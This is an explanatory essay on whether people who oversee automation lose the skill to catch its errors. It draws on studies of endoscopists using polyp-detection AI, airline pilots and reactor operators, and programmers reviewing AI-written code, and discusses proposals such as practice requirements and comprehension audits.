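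The less experienced group did benefit from AI, so it is the better test of whether doctors lose something afterwards. But these doctors were also gaining experience. On average, they did their first-phase colonoscopies about 7 months after joining the trial and their last-phase ones about 24 months after. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss caused by AI. It is unclear how much learning to expect, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stayed flat after their first 300 colonoscopies.

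Neither study had a parallel group of doctors who never used AI, which would have shown how detection changed over the same months for other reasons. With such a group, the Polish researchers could have separated the effect of AI from that of the suspended screening programme, and the Norwegian researchers could have subtracted the effect of learning.

In a third, longer study, Taishi Okumura and colleagues tracked 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had detection rates of at least 25 percent kept improving in the colonoscopies they did without AI, while the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), treats this as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, though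 it acknowledges that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. However, the editorial wrongly attributes the fall in the Polish study especially to less experienced doctors, when that study included none. Okumura's doctors could also have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, a weakness shared by the study of Norwegian beginners.

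### Doctors who learned with AI

These doctors had all learned colonoscopy before they used AI, whereas the worry about never-skilling concerns people who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists in Poland, three trained with detection software and three without. All six had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did without AI after training.

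When working without AI, doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, against 30.3 percent for those who had not, a difference of 5.3 points (2.9 to 7.6). They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, in 12.5 percent of patients, against 7.1 percent. Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's false alarms may have helped, because trainees who have to check one after another may get used to inspecting the bowel thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did take about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although withdrawal times were missing for 38 percent of the patients.

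The confidence interval makes this result look firmer than it is. It reflects the 6,000 patients, but the comparison is between two groups of three doctors. The doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, they had different mentors, and there is no record of how well they detected adenomas during training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. With so much variation between individuals, two groups of three could easily differ by five percentage points regardless of the software they had used.

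Still, the result goes against the simplest version of the never-skilling argument, that anyone who learns with AI ends up worse without it. Colonoscopy may be a favourable case for learning with AI, because the trainees handled the camera and judged each polyp themselves, and the box showed them at once where to look again. A junior lawyer who receives a finished contract from AI doesn't get that kind of practice.

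Orzeszko and colleagues cite a survey in which 95.5 percent of endoscopists expected AI to have a positive effect on their practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) later surveyed lung specialists about the risk of losing skill. For *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (2026), the World Endoscopy Organization put 23 statements about AI to endoscopists. It recruited them through its newsletter and personal emails, which may have attracted those with an interest in the technology. Such surveys can show whether doctors would accept measures against skill loss, such as regular practice without AI, but not whether the loss is happening, since doctors may be as unaware of it as AccComp's accountants were.

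### Catching what the software misses

All these studies measure what doctors find with the AI off, but a doctor overseeing the AI works with it on, and has to dismiss its false alarms and notice polyps it leaves unmarked. How well doctors find polyps unaided is only loosely related to how well they notice the ones the AI leaves unmarked.

Suppose that 100 adenomas appear on the screen and the software marks 90 of them. A doctor working alone would find 75, made up of 69 that the software marks and 6 that it misses. With the software on, the two together find 96, provided she follows up every mark and searches as carefully as before. If her unaided total then drops by ten, all of them adenomas that the software would have marked, the two together still find 96. If she instead loses only the six that the software misses, her unaided total drops less, to 69, but the combined total falls to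 90 because she no longer catches anything the software misses.

The Polish figures don't show which kind of adenoma the doctors were missing. They also exclude sessile serrated lesions, a flat type of polyp that can lead to cancer too. AI seems to help less with these lesions than with adenomas, so finding them depends more on the doctor. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be larger for these lesions because they take more mental effort to detect. The doctors in Orzeszko's AI-trained group had a higher detection rate for sessile lesions, which is the most encouraging result on this point, but it comes from only three people.

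Even a doctor who detects polyps very well unaided may search less well while the software is on. In a Montreal study of 1,700 colonoscopies, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, the detection rate with AI fell from 49.9 percent in a doctor's first three procedures of the day to 39.9 percent in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at around 40 percent all day. Skills don't erode within a day, so tiredness with the alerts is a better explanation. Automation bias could have a similar effect. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that accuracy in studies of medical image reading fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

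Some evidence also suggests that the software draws attention to the wrong things. A letter about Okumura's study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, although the two groups of patients were well matched. The rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high without AI. The letter suggests that the boxes may keep doctors busy with trivial polyps. This is one reading of secondary results from one centre, but an overall detection rate would hide such a failure of oversight because it counts a tiny adenoma as much as a large one.

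A more direct test would score doctors on the polyps the software fails to mark. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) argues that endoscopists need a way to report such misses. These reports would help improve the software, but they would include only the misses that a doctor noticed. A clinic could score doctors more fairly by having a second doctor repeat some examinations and count the unmarked polyps that the first doctor missed.

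## Pilots and reactor operators who must keep practising

Researchers can make an instrument fail in a flight simulator, switch off the warning that should report the fault, and see what the pilot does. They can't run a similar test on doctors looking for polyps in real patients, so aviation offers a closer look at what people miss when automation fails silently. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also require a minimum of recent practice, the most obvious remedy for fading skill.

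### Sixteen pilots without their automation

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, and its flight director shows a pilot flying by hand which way to steer. A flight management computer follows the route, and an alerting system monitors the instruments for faults. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) took these aids away from 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

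The researchers expected a split between manual and mental skills because of a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Those pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. Airline pilots who use automation keep flying, so it was unclear whether their skills would decline in the same way.

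The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand. On the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets with all the automation on, 11 with the flight director but no autopilot, and 7 with neither. Chance could explain these differences. They almost never strayed off course, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without either aid. They made more errors after an abandoned landing, when a pilot has a lot to do at once, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

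The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to find their way with radio beacons instead of the computer, and none of them had been practising this. Fifteen could tune the receiver correctly, but only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They remembered how to work the equipment but lost their mental picture of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that pilots "have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

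The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings. The table counts pilots out of 16.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
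| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed every fault, but many then kept following the faulty instrument although a working one was in view. The airspeed fault left them no working instrument to follow, and half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they had the aircraft under control. Human oversight requires both detecting and correcting errors, and these pilots were much better at detecting them.

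About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 percent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the ability to do it themselves. But easily distracted pilots might do badly on such tests even if they had lost no skill.

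The study did not test the same pilots earlier or include a comparison group that used less automation, so it measures how well they performed unaided but not how far their performance had fallen. All 16 pilots were volunteers. The researchers also told the copilot not to point out problems, although a real copilot would point them out.

### Recent practice and total experience

Studies that measured hand control more finely found that it does fade. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without the flight director. Captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets made up four equal groups. The long-haul pilots, who make far fewer flights a month, flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours, hours on the same aircraft type or time since flight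 school.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline.

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
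| Outside licensing limits | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The captains had more than four times the first officers' experience, yet their typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice as large. Age and aircraft type could explain some of the difference, since the captains were 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. The first officers had also done more hand flying in their latest simulator sessions. The study of 126 pilots handles age better because it included captains and first officers from both fleets, but the long-haul pilots still flew different aircraft from the others.

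These results conflict with Casner's less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues recorded every deviation and used a stricter limit. A pilot whose skills had declined by Haslbeck's measure could easily still pass Casner's.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) suggests that hand control may not last. Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and on average they scored below 4, the standard for an airline licence. They averaged 3.2 for take-offs and 2.4 for holding patterns, in which a pilot circles while waiting to land. They may have done worst on holding patterns because these require more tracking of position than take-offs do. Most of the pilots had said they regularly flew by hand at lower altitudes, and Gillen found that the pilots overrated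 their own skill.

The German studies measured precision on the controls, which matters when a pilot has to take over manually. A supervising pilot needs to know where the aircraft should be and whether the instruments make sense, and Casner's navigation and fault tests come closer to measuring that. Casner's results are more relevant to people who review contracts or tax reports, because that work doesn't depend on manual skill, but they come from the smaller study.

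### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, although its engines and controls had worked throughout. Haslbeck and colleagues cite the accident as a prominent sign that pilots lack manual flying skill. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators (BEA), only partly supports this.

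The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Within a minute it was entering a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he did not recognise the stall either.

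The copilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that fault. Casner's pilots also noticed the airspeed fault and then struggled with it, but 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning.

BEA found that the copilots had never trained in hand flying at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Apart from their basic training, they had experienced stalls only in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the warning expected. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, and the causes BEA listed include missing training but not the loss of a skill these copilots once had. BEA did, however, question the assumption that pilots who learn to recognise a stall early on will still recognise one years later, after experiencing hardly any in between. An internal Air France review had also found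 that some long-haul pilots flew poorly.

Cockpit design made the situation harder to understand. The crew received no message that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and reappeared, sometimes directing the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell very low, so raising the nose could silence it and lowering the nose could set it off again. Even a well-practised pilot would have faced these signals, and the shock when the autopilot disconnected.

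BEA studied other crews who had earlier lost their speed readings at cruising altitude. None had applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. They avoided an accident because their aircraft stayed close to the intended path. If most crews misread a warning, the fault probably lies more in how airlines train pilots and how manufacturers design the warning than in one crew's fading skill. BEA recommended that the European Aviation Safety Agency require pilots to regularly practise hand-flying the approach to a stall and the recovery, including at high altitude.

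### Encouraging practice and requiring it

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, issued a non-binding safety alert encouraging them to let pilots fly manually more often, in training and on normal flights. Members of Congress separately asked auditors at the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General to examine how the FAA made sure that pilots could monitor automated systems and still fly well by hand. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines and reported the results in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

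The FAA could not determine how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but they had no industry-wide data to check this. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew. Tests did not reliably make pilots fly manually either. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes.

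An FAA rule published in November 2013 requires some practice, although airlines had until 2019 to comply. Pilots must now train in the simulator to cope with unreliable airspeed and recover from stalls, two problems that the crew of Air France 447 faced. They must also fly arrivals and departures by hand, and airlines must test them on this. The FAA told the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that the rule would maintain manual skill. The office replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the practice would be enough.

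American airline pilots must also have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days, according to Gan and Gan, who cite 14 CFR 121.439. The long-haul captains in the 57-pilot study had averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days. At that rate they would make about ten in 90 days, about three times the American minimum, yet a quarter of them still flew outside licensing limits. Three landings also give a pilot little practice in diagnosing a faulty instrument.

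Gan and Gan describe more demanding rules for reactor operators, set out in 10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59. To keep active status, an operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. All licensed operators take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

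Operators need the yearly practice because an ordinary shift in an automated control room may consist mostly of watching. As Bainbridge worried, an operator could work the minimum number of shifts each quarter and get no better at handling an emergency. The shifts keep her familiar with the plant, the exercises let her practise handling rare situations, and the test can show whether either has worked.

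There is less evidence that required practice works than that a lack of practice does harm. The German studies link recent flying to precision, but they did not assign anyone extra practice. In the 747 simulator, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the three faults no better than the others. Seven is a small group, but the researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for new ones. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study that similarly found that responses learned in predictable training may not carry over to real flights. BEA also criticised simulator sessions because trainees more or less know which failure is coming.

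### What an office could copy

Office workers can practise without a simulator. A law firm can take a closed file, remove the AI system's draft and ask a lawyer to write the contract from scratch, or it can leave something out of a draft on purpose and see whether she notices. She also doesn't need to react as fast as a pilot. The crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute before the aircraft began to stall, but a lawyer who is unsure about a clause can usually ask a colleague or come back to it the next day. The firm's lawyers would need to be able to do the whole job themselves mainly when the system was unavailable, as AccComp's staff did after the company withdrew its software.

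Aviation's enforcement and testing are harder to copy in law. An airline pilot who has not landed a plane recently is not allowed to carry passengers, but a lawyer can keep a licence without having drafted a supply contract in the past 90 days. The EU AI Act doesn't require recent practice for people who oversee AI systems either. Pilots can be tested against agreed limits for speed, altitude and course, whereas two senior lawyers may disagree about whether a contract needs a particular clause. A law firm would therefore have to settle what counts as an error before it could test anyone. It could avoid that dispute by deliberately leaving something out of a contract and checking whether the lawyer notices, but this would test only for errors that somebody has already thought of. The firm would also need to vary its tests and give no warning, because people can learn what to expect from scripted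 sessions, as pilots can in simulators.

People can get some practice while reviewing the system's work. When a flight management computer calculates a new point to begin the descent, the crew is supposed to make its own rough calculation. An accountant could likewise estimate the year's depreciation before opening the software's report. Casner and colleagues suggest this kind of active monitoring as an alternative to separate exercises, though they question how long people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

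For newcomers, the order of training may matter more than the amount. Casner's results come from pilots who had thoroughly learned to fly by instruments before they relied on automation, and the researchers warn that the findings may not hold if airlines cut back that early training. Airbus designed its A350 course to start with a simulator session of manual flying before introducing the automation. A law firm could have trainees draft contracts unaided before giving them access to the AI system.

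Gan and Gan point out that doing the work by hand gives up the speed, volume and savings that justified the automation. Suppose a firm adopted the reactor operators' seven 8-hour shifts a quarter and had each reviewer draft contracts unaided for those 56 hours, about 11 percent of a full-time job. If a contract takes eight hours to draft and two to review, she would produce seven contracts in that time, which would have taken her 14 hours with the AI system. The firm would therefore lose 42 hours of each reviewer's time every quarter. If a better system cut reviewing to one hour, the firm would lose 49.

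Short exercises would cost less than full drafting, and they may teach some things better. Gan and Gan cite medical education research that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work, so an employer has to check this for each task. How much practice is worth paying for also depends on how often the system fails and how much skill the firm would then need in reserve.

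## Programmers who review code written by AI

Software companies can decide what counts as an error more easily than law firms can, because a developer can run a program and see whether it works. Automatic tests also catch many errors before anyone reads the code. If people in any field can oversee work without the skill to do it themselves, programming is a likely example.

### What a reviewer has to work out

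Developers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers cancel an order within 30 minutes for a refund. An AI system writes the change and two tests. Both tests pass, since an order that is ten minutes old gets a refund and one that is forty minutes old does not.

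The reviewer has to understand what the code is meant to do. The 30-minute cancellation window could start when the customer places the order or when the payment goes through, and the reviewer can't tell from the code which the shop wanted. She also has to follow the program step by step, including when something goes wrong. If it marks the order as cancelled and the payment service then fails to respond to the refund request, the customer has neither the goods nor the money.

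Finally, she has to notice what the code is missing. A customer who presses the button twice quickly may start two copies of the code at once. The order is still active when each copy checks it, so both pay a refund. Every line may do what it should, but none prevents the second refund. This gap is as easy to overlook as the missing price cap in the supply contract.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) divide coding skill into writing code, reading it, debugging it (finding and diagnosing errors) and understanding the concepts behind it. They expect the details of writing code, such as remembering the exact form of a command, to matter less as AI tools spread. They consider the other three skills important for overseeing AI-written code, and ran an experiment to see whether people who learn with AI acquire them.

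### Learning a library with and without AI

Tamkin works at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and Shen did the research as a fellow there. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. A randomly chosen half got an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions on request. The others had only the instructions and a web search.

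Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that ran alongside other functions, and retrieving records while handling the case where one was missing. They all then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI. The quiz covered debugging, code reading and concepts.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points instead of 17. That gap is 0.74 standard deviations and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the sample was so small that the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, which could be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

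The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and it rests on a handful of questions of each type. A plausible explanation is that participants without AI got more practice with errors, since they ran into a median of three while working, compared with one for participants with AI. A typical error in Trio is to leave out the word "await", so that the program prepares a step but never carries it out. Someone who has spent five minutes hunting for that error will probably look for it the next time she reads such code. If the pattern is real, people who learn with AI may be able to follow code without seeing why it fails, which is a serious weakness in a reviewer.

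How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
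| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the average for programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent, so half of the group accounts for the whole loss. But the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or quicker to learn, and might have scored well however they used it. To find out whether the method itself protects learning, researchers would have to assign it at random.

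This is evidence about never-skilling, since nobody in the experiment already knew Trio. The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants had no job in which they would need Trio later. The group without AI may also have had a slight head start, because six of its members got full marks on an earlier test of related concepts, compared with three of the AI users. The experiment's design partly explains why AI didn't clearly save time. In a pilot with 20 people, those with AI were much faster because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, and the researchers then added hints. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further because agents leave even less for the person to do, but they tested only a chat assistant.

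### Engineers who supervise Claude

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on people who already knew how to code. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so most of what they did with Claude still needed supervision.

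Some engineers worried about losing the skill they needed to supervise Claude, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One said that engineers who debug a hard problem alone read a lot of irrelevant code and learn how the system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so they don't learn this. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer, and said it took experience to recognise the danger.

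Other employees were unconcerned. One admitted to losing coding skill but expected to regain it if needed, and another doubted that coding would ever return to how it was before AI. But AccComp's accountants were still relearning their work about two years after they lost their software, and an engineer who has to judge today's code can't wait that long. Some Anthropic employees occasionally solve a problem without Claude to maintain their skills.

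All of this is self-reported, and Anthropic did not test anyone's skill. The responses were not anonymous, and the company interviewed the first 53 people to reply, who may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. Employees also had a reason to speak well of their employer's product, which makes their worries somewhat more credible than their praise. Anthropic's analysis of 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool is stronger evidence that people were giving Claude less input. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2. These figures do not measure how well people supervised Claude.

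Anthropic's engineers have since handed much more of the writing to Claude. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show who designed the changes or how closely anyone read them. If reviewers stay skilled by writing code, engineers there now get far less of the practice they need than when they answered the survey.

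Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. These are two people's accounts, and neither shows whether the person has lost the ability to judge the code or has stopped trying.

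### More changes than reviewers can read

A reviewer who has the necessary skills may still approve a bad change because 20 others are waiting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where this pressure grew quickly. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company had reached the target.

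The number of pull requests had more than tripled since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many, and their median length had risen from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Most of that drop was in reviews with a written comment, which fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

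The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed number of hours for careful reading, but it doesn't rule out fading skill, because the share of pull requests they commented on also fell. An approval without comment isn't always careless, since the AI reviewer may already have pointed out the faults.

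To find out, the company could plant errors in pull requests, as in the test for contract reviewers, and set no time limit. Reviewers who then found the kinds of errors they had been missing would need fewer pull requests to review or more colleagues to share the work. The supply of those colleagues depends on whether companies keep hiring junior developers.

Reviewers are also turning to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the developers studied used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews for the study suggest that the growing number of pull requests may have led them to use it, though the survey data can't establish the cause.

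### Code the reviewer did not write

A reviewer with skill and time may still not know the code she is reviewing. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Most were experienced, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, for example by listing things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work. They mostly reviewed the result afterwards, which they found hard because they hadn't written the code themselves. One developer who wanted to change a detail as small as a font size first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code. Another compared reading the code to reading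 a stranger's handwriting. When the developers asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed other parts.

These programmers' problem resembles that of the contract reviewer who had not followed the correspondence with the supplier. They knew how to program but did not know this program well, so coding exercises would not help them much, but writing part of the change themselves might. One developer did write the central piece of code when the agent's plan missed the point, though he did it to steer the agent.

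Some developers in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had done what its plan described or that code was correct because it passed tests. They were stricter when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system because colleagues relied on him to know what it did, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A study of 17 heavy users can show why people take shortcuts, but not how many errors get through as a result. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of the code.

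### Whether agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that current ways of building and using agents make human oversight worse. Their argument has roughly five steps and combines overload with fading skill.

1. Nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, and checking its output does not reliably reveal a harmful action along the way, such as a deleted file. Someone therefore has to oversee it while it works.
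2. The agent produces more plans, actions and text than a person can follow. It also asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.
3. Deskilling and never-skilling leave people less able to judge the agent's work.
4. Overseers fall back on shortcuts and miss errors.
5. Companies train AI models on human feedback, so poor oversight may carry over into later models.

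Step 2 has the strongest evidence, at least on volume. He et al. measured how reviewers' load grew and their comments thinned out, but studied finished pull requests, not requests for permission from a running agent. Step 1 is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on what the agent can reach. Some interviewed developers ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage.

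Shen and Tamkin's experimental results support step 3 for newcomers. For experienced programmers, the evidence is what Anthropic's engineers said about themselves and research in other fields. For example, the paper cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and treats it as initial evidence. It is doubtful that this finding applies to a programmer with 20 years of practice.

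Dhanorkar and colleagues documented the shortcuts in step 4, but the developers in their study took them to save effort, so the shortcuts may have little to do with lost skill. Passi co-wrote both papers, so the interviews are not independent support for the argument. Step 5 is a possibility the paper raises, and the studies of programmers provide no direct evidence for or against it.

The evidence that agents overload reviewers is much stronger than the evidence that they make experienced reviewers less capable. To show a loss of capability, someone would have to test the same programmers without AI before and after a year of working with agents. There is little data even on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026).

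Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want the makers of agents to build in pauses and displays that help people understand again what the agent is doing. They ask the organisations that use agents to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their domain expertise. Rotation and pauses would help with overload even if no one had lost any skill.

### An oral examination for AI-written work

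Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would check whether people still understand what they approve. The audits are for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Three of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code.

1. Independent auditors follow the company's research and select a contribution, such as an experiment with its conclusions or a change to the way the company trains a model. One contribution may include hundreds of separate agent runs.
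2. The auditors study it and call in the people responsible, meaning those who directed the work and accepted the results.
3. These people explain the contribution without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand its design, what the code does and how the work was done, and be familiar with the main findings. They don't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does beyond what experts in the field generally know.
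4. The auditors grade the team as a whole. No individual has to know everything, but somebody responsible must understand each important part.
5. If the team fails, it stops developing the contribution, and the company holds back any release that depends on it until the team has made up the gap. The team can appeal.
6. If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything. The company must also withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards until the failures stop.

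At the online shop, an auditor might ask what happens when a customer presses the button twice. A developer who had only looked at the test results would struggle to answer. The audit would catch this whether the developer lacked skill, time or knowledge of the code, and the threat of a pause would give the company a reason to provide whatever was lacking. Because auditors examine only a sample, the process should take much less work than reading everything. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if they may have to explain their work. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

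The case for the audits is still indirect. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had declined. This suggests a remedy is needed, but it doesn't show that audits would work. A team that didn't understand its contribution when approving it could still pass by studying it in the week before the meeting. Explaining how a program works also doesn't show that someone can find a flaw in it, so an audit would be more convincing if it included a few planted errors. The auditors themselves would need to acquire enough domain expertise to ask about the second press of the button.

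### Tests and AI reviewers instead of reading

Some programmers think people can stop reading most code. Several of Anthropic's engineers compared AI to the programming languages that freed earlier programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. One conceded that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result, but they still produce working software. Chan and colleagues draw a similar comparison and note that bugs are rare in compilers, the programs that translate such languages into machine instructions.

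The comparison is imperfect because a compiler applies fixed rules to a precise text. An agent receives instructions in everyday language and has to fill in what they leave open, such as when the shop's 30 minutes begin. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often could not tell in advance how much detail an agent needed.

The best evidence in favor of reading less comes from the company where the load on reviewers doubled. After its reviewers began reading less, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. That share should have risen if reviewers had been catching many serious errors that nothing else caught. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality.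 They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain.

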